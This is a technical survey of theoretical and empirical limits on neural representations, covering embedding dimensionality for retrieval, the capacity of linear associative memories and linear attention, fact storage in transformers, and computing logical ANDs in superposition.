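With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for groups of 10, 425 for groups of 100 and 3,296 for groups of 1,000. Weller and colleagues warn that web search engines usually use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

The last two figures are misleading, though, because a margin of 0.1 is impossible for such large groups. If the document vectors are perpendicular, the best query for a group points along the sum of its vectors. Each relevant document then scores 1/√k and every other document scores 0, which gives γ = 1/(2√k). *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) showed that essentially no larger margin is possible when n is much larger than k, even with unlimited dimensions. For groups of 100, the largest γ is about 0.05.

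### The best margin needs few dimensions

Without a minimum margin, very few dimensions are enough. To retrieve every pair, give each document a different number t and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). For the pair with the numbers a and b, use the coefficients of the polynomial

ε − (t − a)²(t − b)²

as the query vector. The dot product of the query and a document is the value of the polynomial at that document's t. This is ε for the two relevant documents and negative for all others, if ε is small enough. Rescaling the vectors to unit length does not change these signs. The same method retrieves any group of k documents in 2k + 1 dimensions.

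As with the circle, the margins can be tiny. For pairs among 50,000 documents, Bangachev and colleagues derive a guaranteed margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹. They stress that retrieval needs a larger margin to tolerate small changes in a document and to let engineers store the vectors at lower precision.

Their main theorem shows that on the order of k log n dimensions are enough to come close to the best possible margin for every group of k documents among n. For a fixed k, this number grows only logarithmically with n. A matching lower bound shows that a margin of order 1/√k requires on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions.

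The proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If we negate the vectors of the documents that a query should reject, a query vector with margin γ exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least γ. Any such average is close to the plain average of O(1/γ²) of the vectors. The lemma therefore only has to preserve the lengths of these plain averages, and their number depends on n and γ but not on the number of queries. Once these lengths are preserved, suitable query vectors must exist.

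For linear readouts with a threshold to work for every set of k features, the number of dimensions had to grow roughly as k². Retrieval avoids this because a query vector can point in whatever direction best separates its group, while the hidden vector in a readout has to be the sum of the active features' directions.

Bangachev and colleagues also reinterpret an experiment in which Weller and colleagues optimized vectors directly, without an embedding model, to retrieve every pair of documents. Weller and colleagues increased the number of documents until the optimization failed, then fitted a cubic curve that predicted a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They used the InfoNCE loss, which makes documents compete through a softmax. Bangachev and colleagues used a sigmoid loss, which treats whether each document matches a query as a separate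 yes-or-no question. They needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The cubic curve therefore reflects the choice of loss more than a geometric limit.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also tested whether real embedding models can retrieve many different combinations of documents. Their dataset, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents are relevant. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly all of them.

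The best embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20 percent of the relevant documents among their top 100 results. When they searched only the 46 documents relevant to at least one query, their top two results included fewer than 60 percent of the correct documents. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on the full dataset. But its score fell by almost 90 percent on a version of the smaller test that replaced words in the documents with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly.

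Models with more dimensions did better, which Weller and colleagues took as support for their theory. But the models had far more dimensions than they needed, since directly optimized vectors solved the 46-document version in only 12. Training on similar queries barely helped, raising the share of relevant documents in the top ten from almost nothing to at most 2.8 percent.

### When a good query vector exists but is hard to learn

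In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (October 2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues separated the two possible causes of failure. They kept the document vectors from existing models and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each query. The result is a lower bound on how well retrieval can work with those document vectors. They then trained the part of the model that turns queries into vectors and tested it on new queries.

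The table gives recall, the share of relevant documents found, on new queries for six of the 20 datasets. For each query, each system returned as many documents as were relevant. The first two columns of results use document vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which have 2,560 dimensions.

| Dataset | Best query vectors found | Trained query encoder | Multi-vector model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 1.000 | 0.068 | 0.998 |
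| BRIGHT, biology | 0.954 | 0.189 | 0.240 |
| BRIGHT, LeetCode | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.078 |
| BEIR, SciFact | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.760 |
| BEIR, Quora | 0.984 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| BEIR, TREC-COVID | 0.737 | 0.470 | 0.284 |

On LIMIT, the document vectors allowed perfect retrieval. The trained encoder achieved it on the training queries but failed on new ones. The multi-vector model keeps a separate vector for each token, so it can match a word in the query to the same word in a document. That suits LIMIT, but the model did no better than the single-vector encoder on most of the other datasets in the table. The geometry of the vectors clearly limited retrieval on TREC-COVID, where a query has hundreds of relevant documents.

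Some of these gaps could have causes other than the difficulty of training the encoders. Each BRIGHT dataset had only 53 to 135 training queries, which is very few for learning to answer new ones. The best query vectors also only had to rank the documents correctly, by any margin. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a different training method might do better.

They also proved that learning can be hard even when a small network could do the task perfectly. In their artificial task, each document has a binary code, and a query's keywords determine which code to look for. Each digit of that code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of keywords from that digit's hidden list. A learner that sees only approximate averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to do noticeably better than chance. The proof does not cover learners that can use individual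 examples, which can find the hidden lists quickly by solving linear equations.

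## Storing facts and context in one matrix

A network can add many associations together in one matrix and read any of them back with a single multiplication, whereas a retrieval system keeps a separate vector for every document. Such a matrix is called a linear associative memory, and it is a simple model of how language models store facts in their weights. Linear attention, an alternative to standard attention that needs less computation, uses the same kind of matrix to store the text a model has read so far.

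### Adding outer products

Each association consists of a key x and a value y, both vectors with d coordinates. The key might stand for "France" and the value for "Paris". The outer product yxᵀ is a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row a and column b is coordinate a of y times coordinate b of x. The oldest version of the memory, which Kohonen described in 1972, adds up the outer products of all n pairs:

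M = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

To look up a key, multiply the matrix by it. An outer product yxᵀ multiplied by a vector q gives (x · q)y, so if the keys have length 1,

Mxⱼ = yⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ) yᵢ

Looking up a key returns its value plus every other stored value, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the one being looked up. For example, suppose the keys x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have the values y₁ = (1, 0) and y₂ = (0, 1). The keys overlap by 0.6, so looking up x₁ returns y₁ + 0.6y₂ = (1, 0.6).

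If the keys are perpendicular, the extra terms vanish and recall is exact, but at most d keys can be perpendicular to each other. Choosing a different matrix does not raise this limit. Among more than d keys, at least one is a linear combination of the others, so any matrix returns the same combination of their values for it, even if that key was meant to have a different value.

### Choosing among known values

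A language model doesn't need the exact value, because it only has to pick the right token from a fixed list. In the example, the readout (1, 0.6) scores 1 with y₁ and 0.6 with y₂, so the right value, y₁, still has the highest score.

With random keys and values of length about 1, this greatly changes the capacity. Each of the n unwanted values enters the readout with a weight of about 1/√d, so together they form a vector of length about √(n/d). That vector points in an essentially random direction, so its dot product with any one candidate is smaller by another factor of √d. The cross-talk on each score is therefore about (√n)/d. For d = 1,024 and n = 48,600, the unwanted part of the readout is 6.9 times as long as the wanted value, but it shifts a typical score by only 0.22.

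The right value has to beat all n − 1 others, and the largest of n random scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. Setting this equal to the right value's score of 1 gives

√(2n ln n)/d = 1, or n ln n/d² = 1/2

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this rough calculation gives the exact limit for random Gaussian vectors as n and d grow. Some matrix almost certainly recalls every pair if n ln n/d² stays below 1/2, and almost certainly none does if it stays above 1/2. They had conjectured the constant 1/2 in May 2026, and Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently predicted it in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics.

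For d = 1,024, the limit is about 48,600 pairs, or 47 times the number of dimensions. Real matrices of this size should hold somewhat more, because the formula converges slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues found that their trained matrices exceeded the limit at every size they tested. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected condition of roughly d² = 2n ln n − 3n ln ln n, which would raise the limit to about 70,000 pairs.

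The logarithm corresponds to the log₂ n bits needed to identify one of n values, so at the limit the matrix stores about 0.72 bits per entry, whatever its size. Any model that uses a fixed number of bits per parameter needs at least on the order of n log n parameters to store n arbitrary facts of this kind, so no such model can improve on the matrix by more than a constant factor.

### How the best matrix differs from the plain sum

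The plain sum of outer products recalls every pair reliably if n ln n/d² is below 1/8, which is only a quarter of the limit. For d = 1,024, that allows up to about 13,800 pairs. An earlier proof by Nichani and colleagues (2024) guaranteed success only when d² exceeds a constant times n(log n)⁴.

The plain sum falls short because cross-talk shifts the right scores about as much as the wrong ones, so with tens of thousands of keys, some right scores end up far below 1. At n = 30,000 and d = 1,024, a normal approximation suggests that about 4 percent of lookups fail.

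A better matrix raises the weak scores and lowers the strong ones. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the scores trained matrices gave to wrong values followed a normal distribution, as they do with the plain sum. The scores for right values clustered tightly just above the level that the largest wrong score was likely to reach, so the matrix wasted no capacity on raising some of them higher than necessary.

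Barnfield and colleagues use a simpler repair to prove that the limit is achievable. They split the coordinates into a large block and a small reserve, store every pair in the large block as a plain sum, and list the pairs whose margins are too small. They then add outer products for only those pairs in the reserve, each weighted by how much its margin falls short. Because few pairs need repair, they cause little cross-talk there. The method is poorly suited to realistic sizes because the reserve takes up d/(ln n)^(1/8) coordinates, a share that shrinks very slowly as n grows. At d = 1,024 and the limiting n, the reserve would take up about 760 of the 1,024 coordinates.

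The proof that no matrix can do better starts from the fact that correct recall requires (yᵢ − yⱼ) · Mxᵢ > 0 for every key xᵢ and every wrong value yⱼ. Above the limit, there are almost always positive multiples of these inequalities whose left-hand sides add up to zero for every M. If a matrix satisfied all the inequalities, that sum would also have to be positive, so no such matrix exists.

If a later layer can refine the answer, the right value doesn't have to score highest. Barnfield and colleagues worked out how many pairs fit if nearly every right value has to outscore the average of the k top-scoring wrong ones, which puts it in the top k. The number of pairs then grows in proportion to d², without the logarithm.

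| Requirement, for d = 1,024 | Pairs, in the large-d limit |
|---|---|
| Exact recall of arbitrary values | 1,024 |
| Right value scores highest, plain sum | about 13,800 |
| Right value scores highest, best matrix | about 48,600 |
| Right value in the top 1 percent for nearly every key, best matrix | about 129,000 |

The matrix can also have a low rank. Giorlandino and colleagues studied the product of a d-by-m matrix and an m-by-d matrix, which is a two-layer network without a nonlinearity. They proved that such a product can reach n ln n/d² = 0.46 with m = d/2, and 0.31 with m = d/4. With m = d/4, the product has half as many parameters as a full matrix but holds more than 60 percent as much. They proved that these values are also upper limits, but only for a simplified problem in which every key has its own separate set of wrong values.

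### Facts in a transformer's weights

Overlapping embeddings need far fewer parameters than perpendicular ones. Perpendicular embeddings for 10,000 tokens need 10,000 dimensions, and a matrix that maps them to one another has 100 million entries. With random embeddings, the limit above implies that about 430 dimensions and 185,000 entries are enough to store one fact about each token.

Nichani and colleagues extended this idea to a one-layer version of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. They proved that with fixed random embeddings, the number of facts it can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The facts can be in the attention matrices or in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of the layer that contains neurons. An MLP with m neurons has about md weights in each of its two layers, so it can store many facts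 even when d is small, if m is large.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, found a way to set the weights so that the MLP needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than in the earlier construction. Their MLP first turns each key into a short code, then expands it linearly into a vector that scores highest with the right value. The MLP's size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as that of trained MLPs.

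They also found that the coherence μ of the value embeddings, their largest overlap, poorly predicts how large an MLP has to be, with an R² of about 0.44 for their constructed MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones. A measure they call decodability predicted the size with an R² above 0.97. For each value, they find the output vector that best separates it from all the others and measure the margin relative to the distance between the values. Decodability is the smallest of these margins. It depends on the differences between value embeddings, so adding the same vector to all of them leaves it unchanged but can raise their coherence almost to 1. This may be the case in Gemma 7B, a working model whose output vectors nearly all point the same way.

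Smaller embeddings make better use of parameters, but they can be harder to train. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that reads L random tokens, one of which carries a marker. The model must learn to attend to the marked token and output its partner under a fixed one-to-one rule. With a vocabulary of n tokens, the model needs about n ln n training examples just to see every token once.

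For short sequences, this minimum is also enough, even with the smallest embeddings that can hold all the facts. For long ones, the model needs either more dimensions or more examples. Without an MLP, and with L much larger than d, their condition reduces to roughly

N ≥ √n L²/d^1.5

where N is the number of examples. Halving d then multiplies the necessary data by about 2.8. The theorem covers only three steps of gradient descent, but the researchers observed similar scaling in networks that they trained until the error was low. They also proved that part of the trade-off is unavoidable for any method that learns only from the gradients of the untrained network.

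### Putting the facts in the embeddings

All these results take the embeddings as given and store the facts in the weights between them. Real models learn their embeddings, so the facts could be stored there instead. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) considered n subjects, such as people, each with R relations, such as birthplace, occupation and native language. They proved that an embedding dimension and an MLP width both of order R log n are enough to store all nR facts.

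In this construction, a subject's embedding contains one block of coordinates for each relation, and the block holds a code for the answer. The MLP detects which relation the question concerns and uses ReLUs to suppress every other block. It stores no facts about particular people. Only the R answers for one subject share a vector, so facts about different people don't interfere. The total number of parameters stays about the same, because each of the n embeddings now holds R answers. But looking up an embedding takes much less computation than multiplying by a large matrix.

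Small transformers learned similar solutions when trained. Their embeddings were approximately sums of one vector per relation, and the dimension needed for recall scaled as predicted. In the most direct test, the researchers froze the MLP and replaced the subject embeddings with new ones that encoded entirely different facts. The MLP produced correct answers about the new facts without further training, so it could not have been a lookup table for the old ones.

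This mechanism has trouble with questions that combine several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer in one pass, the model needs either an MLP wide enough to store all nR facts or embeddings that already contain the answer for every chain of relations. With 10 relations, there are 1,000 chains of length three. If the model can write out the intermediate answers, embeddings of nearly the original size are enough. The experiments used artificial facts about single-token subjects. In a language model, a name often spans several tokens, so a vector with this structure would have to form in a later layer.

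### Linear attention

The same matrix can store the text a model is reading. In standard softmax attention, every token produces a key and a value, and each new token compares its query with all the earlier keys. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, show what happens if the weights are plain dot products instead. The output for a query q is then

(x₁ · q)y₁ + … + (xₜ · q)yₜ = (y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₜxₜᵀ)q

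The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on q. The model can therefore add each new outer product to a running total and discard the individual keys and values:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + yₜxₜᵀ

If keys and values each have 256 coordinates, M has 65,536 entries regardless of the text's length. Storing the keys and values of 32,768 tokens separately takes 256 times as many numbers. However, because M is a sum of outer products, the key-value pairs stored in it interfere with one another.

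The additive update handles changed facts especially badly. Suppose a text gives a door code as 4 and later changes it to 7. If both statements produce the same key, looking up that key returns the sum of the two values, with no indication of which is current.

### The delta rule

The delta rule fixes this by checking what the memory already returns for the new key and writing only the difference:

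Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + β(yₜ − Mₜ₋₁xₜ)xₜᵀ

For each token, the model sets the write strength β between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and keys of length 1, multiplying the new matrix by xₜ gives exactly yₜ, so the new door code replaces the old one. DeltaNet is linear attention with this rule.

Keys that merely overlap are a different matter. Writing xₜ changes the readout of every other key xᵢ by the correction multiplied by xₜ · xᵢ. The two keys from the first example, which overlap by 0.6, show the effect:

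| Method | Readout for x₁, ideally (1, 0) | Readout for x₂, ideally (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Delta rule, each pair written once | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, pairs written repeatedly | approaches (1, 0) | approaches (0, 1) |

After a single pass, the newer pair is stored perfectly, but the older pair's margin has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04. Repeated passes would repair both, but a model usually processes each statement in a text only once.

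Newer versions add ways to forget. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 before each write. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate number for each key coordinate, and Gated DeltaNet-2 also sets the strengths of erasing and writing separately. Forgetting clears old cross-talk, but it also weakens old facts that may still be useful.

### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

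In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how many pairs such memories hold in practice. They gave small models a list of random key and value tokens, then asked for the value of each key. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them values, a memory with S entries recalled about S/32 pairs. With four times the vocabulary, it recalled about S/36. Dividing the entries differently among separate matrices made little difference. Accuracy fell smoothly as the list grew, as expected from interference.

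The argument for a single random matrix suggests a limit of about S/(2 ln v) pairs when there are v possible values, which is S/17 for the smaller vocabulary and S/19 for the larger. The trained models reached roughly half that limit. The comparison is loose because the models learned their own embeddings and the experiment counted correct answers instead of requiring every answer to be right.

The S/36 rule predicted that a single layer of the size used in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. They tested this prediction with 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs, and plain additive attention recalled 3,018.

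Language models with the same kind of memory make much less use of it. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. On most tokens, the linear models predicted about as well as a softmax model. Their loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher when the next token completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the text. The gap was largest, at 0.52 to 0.85, for rare tokens that had last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier and followed the same token both times. When the preceding tokens differed, the gap was at most 0.20.

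This makes the deficit easy to miss. In one test, the researchers changed the answer to a trivia question in the accompanying document and checked whether the model gave the changed answer. The softmax model gave it 16 percent of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14 percent when the question was asked normally. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, these rates rose to 74 and 60 percent.

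Capacity may go unused partly because ordinary text gives the model little practice at recalling earlier context. Only 1.7 percent of tokens completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier in the text. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Doing both in the last fifth of training closed the long-distance gap to a softmax model with standard training, but made predictions slightly worse overall. The memory size hadn't changed, so at this scale much of the gap came from training.

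### A small exact cache

Another approach is to keep a few pairs outside the matrix. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) adds a cache of 64 exact key-value pairs to every layer of a Gated DeltaNet model. The delta rule already computes a measure of which pairs to keep, which is the size of the correction it writes. A large correction means the memory predicted the value badly, so the pair is a good candidate for the cache.

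Reading from the cache also requires the softmax to put most of its weight on the matching key. When keys and queries have length 1, their scores differ so little that a perfectly matching key among 64 gets only about 3.5 percent of the weight. Cui therefore lengthened the vectors used for the cache, which raised a perfect match's score from about 0.8 to 11. If the other 63 keys are perpendicular to the query, the match then gets 99.9 percent of the weight.

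In the main test, models read filler text containing one fact and were asked for it at the end. At 2,048 tokens, the length used in training, every model found it. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.14 without a cache, 0.24 with a cache of the most recent pairs, and 0.58 with the cache of large corrections. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing which pairs to keep.

The models had 340 million parameters, and Cui trained each of them once and tested it on 100 examples per task. The long texts were 16 times the training length, so some of the decline may come from the unfamiliar length rather than from interference. A cache of this size can't hold everything in a text full of facts. When Cui hid several facts in 8,000 tokens, accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.16 with the cache and between 0.02 and 0.07 without it.

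### Do similar facts make the memory collapse?

The capacity results assume random keys, but facts in a real text often resemble one another. *Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) argues that this similarity makes such memories unreliable after about 20 to 75 related facts, and after as few as five if the facts are very similar. The paper attributes the failure to geometry and concludes that larger models or more training cannot overcome it.

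Their main experiment stored facts of the form "What is the [attribute] of [entity]?" in a plain sum of outer products. The keys were unmodified 384-dimensional vectors from a general-purpose sentence embedding model, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.7. Accuracy fell from 40 percent with 5 facts to 20 percent with 10, 5 percent with 20 and 1.3 percent with 75.

These percentages correspond to one or two correct answers at every size, which suggests that the memory was returning nearly the same answer to every question. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If every pair of keys overlaps by 0.7, the readout for key j is

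Mxⱼ = 0.3yⱼ + 0.7(y₁ + … + yₙ)

The second term is the same for every question and grows with n. If the values are perpendicular, it adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. But these values were embeddings of similar answers, so the term favours the answer most similar to the rest. With 20 facts, an answer whose average similarity to the others is just 0.03 higher gains a lead of about 0.4, more than the 0.3 that the right answer gets from its own term.

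The experiment also multiplied the whole memory by 0.99 at every write. With an overlap of 0.7, this decay alone would make the newest fact outweigh an older one after about 36 further writes, even if the values were perpendicular.

This failure is avoidable in principle, because a suitable matrix can give exact recall for any 75 linearly independent keys in 384 dimensions. In the idealized case where all pairs of keys overlap equally, subtracting their shared component leaves perpendicular keys, and even the plain sum then works. Linear attention computes its keys with trained weights, which can learn to remove a shared component. Zahn and colleagues used the raw embeddings and tested neither trained keys nor the delta rule. They describe their memory as a simplified stand-in and accept that other mechanisms could delay the collapse.

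The delta rule would not have been enough without more distinct keys. If all keys overlap by 0.7 and the memory writes each pair once at full strength, the readout for an old key ends up containing about 0.3 of its own value and 0.7 of the newest one. The newest value outweighs the correct one whenever the overlap is well above one half.

Zahn and colleagues also stored facts that are harder to tell apart, such as the pH of thousands of numbered wine samples. Sentences about the same property had a cosine similarity of 0.96. With 10,000 facts stored, the memory returned the correct answer to only 0.02 percent of questions. Even with random keys and the best possible matrix, 384 dimensions would hold only about 8,200 pairs, fewer than the number stored. When the researchers stored every fact separately and searched by embedding similarity, accuracy was still only 28 percent, so much of the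 confusion was already present in the embeddings.

Lindqvist and Orvieto's additive model recalled 3,018 pairs, which shows that a sum of outer products can hold far more than 75 associations when training shapes the keys. But their keys were unrelated random tokens, so neither study shows how many similar facts a trained memory can distinguish.

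## Computing new features from overlapping ones

Besides storing features and looking up associations, a network computes new features from old ones. For example, it might combine "is a question" and "mentions France" into "is a question about France". Preserving features is easier, because a layer can preserve all of them by copying its input vector, however many there are and whatever they mean. Computing a new feature requires a nonlinear step and weights that specify which old features it depends on. Each neuron supplies one nonlinear step, its ReLU. A layer that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons performs computation in superposition.

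### Absolute values with shared neurons

One of the 2022 toy models had to output the absolute value of each feature, using the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If features don't share neurons, this takes two neurons per feature, and a trained network with three features and six neurons used this solution. In a network with 100 features and 40 neurons, the same solution would cover only 20 features. Each neuron in that network represented a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the neurons mixed features and the network computed approximate absolute values for more of them.

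Some of the shared neurons weighted their features unequally. Suppose a neuron computes a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), then adds a/2 to the first output and 2a to the second. If only feature 2 is active, with a value of −1, then a = 1/2. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives a small error of 1/4. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then a = 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second wrongly receives 4.

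A second neuron fixes this by subtracting, say, 5 from the second output whenever x₁ = 1. That leaves −1, which the ReLU at the output sets to zero. The arrangement fails when both features are active, because the second output then receives 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1. As with storage, sharing is useful only if the features are rarely active together.

### The AND of every pair

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the logical AND of every pair of features, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The AND is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, and a single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

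Their construction uses far fewer:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is then one less than the number of active features it connects to, or 0 if there are none.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

Random subsets work well only in large networks, but a carefully chosen set of seven neurons shows the mechanism for seven features.

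| Neuron | Features it connects to | Output if 1 and 2 are active | Output if 1, 2 and 4 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every pair of features shares exactly two neurons, and no other pair shares the same two. Features 1 and 2 share C and D. If only these two features are active, the readout for their pair is 1. The readout for any other pair includes at most one of C and D, so it is at most 1/2. The same holds for every pair, so a threshold of 3/4 lets seven neurons compute all 21 ANDs correctly whenever at most two features are active.

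When features 1, 2 and 4 are active, six of the neurons output 1. Fifteen pairs then have a readout of 1, but only three of those pairs contain two active features.

Larger networks can work with more active features because each pair of features shares more neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons each connect to each of 1,000 features with probability 1/20, so a pair shares about 25 neurons. If five features are active, a pair with both members active always has a readout of at least 1. For a pair with one active member, each shared neuron has a 1/20 chance of connecting to each of the other four active features, so the readout averages 0.2. If neither member is active, it averages about 0.02. By a Poisson estimate, a threshold just below 1 gives a false positive on fewer than one in a thousand random inputs. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs with about a fiftieth as many neurons.

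### The hidden logarithms

Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, with every readout within ε of the right answer on every input with at most k active features. For a fixed k, this takes a width of order

log⁸n/ε²

when each input feature has its own coordinate. In the proof, each connection has a probability of log²n/√d, so a pair shares about log⁴n neurons. This is enough for random variation to average out for all pairs at once.

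The eighth power matters a great deal at realistic sizes. For a million features, Shi and colleagues calculate that it equals about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms it is about 1.3 × 10⁹, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor that would absorb this difference. At ε = 0.1, the base-2 figure becomes 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. The formula describes how the width grows, but it can't be used to calculate how many neurons a network of a given size needs.

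If the input features already overlap, the layer has to read them and combine them in the same step. Each neuron then adds up many readouts, along with their cross-talk. For this case, the theorem gives a width of order √n/ε², times further powers of log n. (The paper's abstract instead mentions n^(2/3), which matches its later result on deep circuits.)

### ANDs in a random layer

Hänni and colleagues also proved that an untrained layer with random weights makes all these ANDs readable. A simplified case with weights of +1 and −1 shows why. For a given pair of features, a neuron is matched if its weights for the two features have the same sign, and unmatched otherwise. The readout is the average output of the matched neurons minus that of the unmatched ones.

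- If both features are active, half of the matched neurons output 2 and the other half output 0, for an average of 1. The unmatched neurons receive 1 − 1 = 0. The readout is 1.
- If only one feature is active, half of the neurons in each group output 1, so the readout is 0.

Other active features add noise, which averages out over many neurons. The result also covers overlapping inputs. If n is at most some fixed power of d, the error is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The √n in the earlier theorem therefore comes from that theorem's construction and is not inherent to overlapping inputs.

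A linear probe can thus find the AND of two concepts in a layer that never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this is why researchers have been able to probe language models for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts.

### Counting the ways to wire a layer

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for computing with features in superposition. They considered a fixed network design whose parameters can be set to compute any list of m ANDs, in any order. For almost all such lists, the parameters must contain at least on the order of m log m bits.

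The proof works by counting functions. The ANDs of m different pairs of features can be assigned to m outputs in m! ways, and each assignment is a different function. If Alice wants to send Bob a message of log₂(m!) bits, she can use the message to choose one of these assignments and send him the parameters of a network that computes it. Bob activates each pair in turn, sees which output responds, and works out the message from the assignment. If the parameters usually took fewer bits than the message, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. For a million outputs, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits.

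The bound still holds if the network makes some mistakes. Alice and Bob can restrict themselves to assignments that differ on a large share of the inputs, as in an error-correcting code. Bob then picks the assignment closest to what the network computes. The required number of bits remains of order m log m even if the network is wrong on any fixed share of these inputs below one half.

A network with a fixed number of d-by-d weight matrices has on the order of d² parameters. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the network needs

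d ≥ c√(m log m)

neurons per layer, for some positive constant c. Conversely, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d such features. For example, one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 16-bit entries contains about 268 million bits, which limits it to about 12 million outputs. The same 4,096 dimensions have room for trillions of nearly perpendicular directions, and representing m features with a fixed number active takes only on the order of log m dimensions.

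The bound comes from having to specify which inputs feed which outputs, not from computing AND. Adler and Shavit proved the same bound for a layer that only moves m features to new positions in an arbitrary order, because there are also m! ways to do that. The bound doesn't apply to copying the features unchanged, because there is only one way to do it.

Much of the bound comes from the order of the outputs. If the network may return its m ANDs in any order, the number of bits required for error-free computation falls to about m log₂(P/m), where P is the number of possible pairs. When errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit could prove only a bound of order m.

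### An exact construction

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes any list of m ANDs exactly, with overlapping inputs and outputs, using on the order of √m log m neurons. That exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log m). For a million ANDs, with base-2 logarithms and all constants set to 1, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000.

The simplest version works when each input appears in few outputs:

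1. Give each output a channel, which is a random set of about log m neurons.
2. Connect both of the output's inputs to every neuron in its channel with a weight of 1, and give each neuron a bias of −1. Apart from chance overlaps between channels, these neurons output 1 only if both inputs are active.
3. Average the neurons in each channel to estimate the AND.
4. Add up new random codes for the outputs, each scaled by its estimate, and threshold every coordinate of the sum to remove the noise.

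The third step doesn't require the network to build the full list of m numbers, which is far more than the layer has neurons. Averaging and encoding are both linear, so one can multiply their matrices in advance, and the finished network contains only the d-by-d product. Another d-by-d product likewise reads the overlapping inputs and connects them to the channels.

Chance overlaps limit how many outputs can use the same input. An input used in t outputs connects to about t log m neurons, so two such inputs share about (t log m)²/d neurons by chance. With d = √m log m, this reaches log m, the size of a channel, when t is m^(1/4). For inputs used more often, Adler and Shavit give each input its own random set of neurons and read the AND of two inputs from the neurons their sets share, much as Hänni and colleagues do. There are enough neurons for this because relatively few inputs can appear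 in that many outputs. A third method handles ANDs of a frequently used input and a rarely used one.

The random choices occasionally produce a faulty network. The designer can detect this by testing every pair of inputs, then make new random choices. The main guarantee allows only two active inputs, and extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k2ᵏ log n.

### Why the two results don't conflict

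Computing one output for each pair of n features gives m = n(n − 1)/2 outputs, so √m is about 0.7n. Hänni and colleagues compute these outputs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log n, far below Adler and Shavit's bound.

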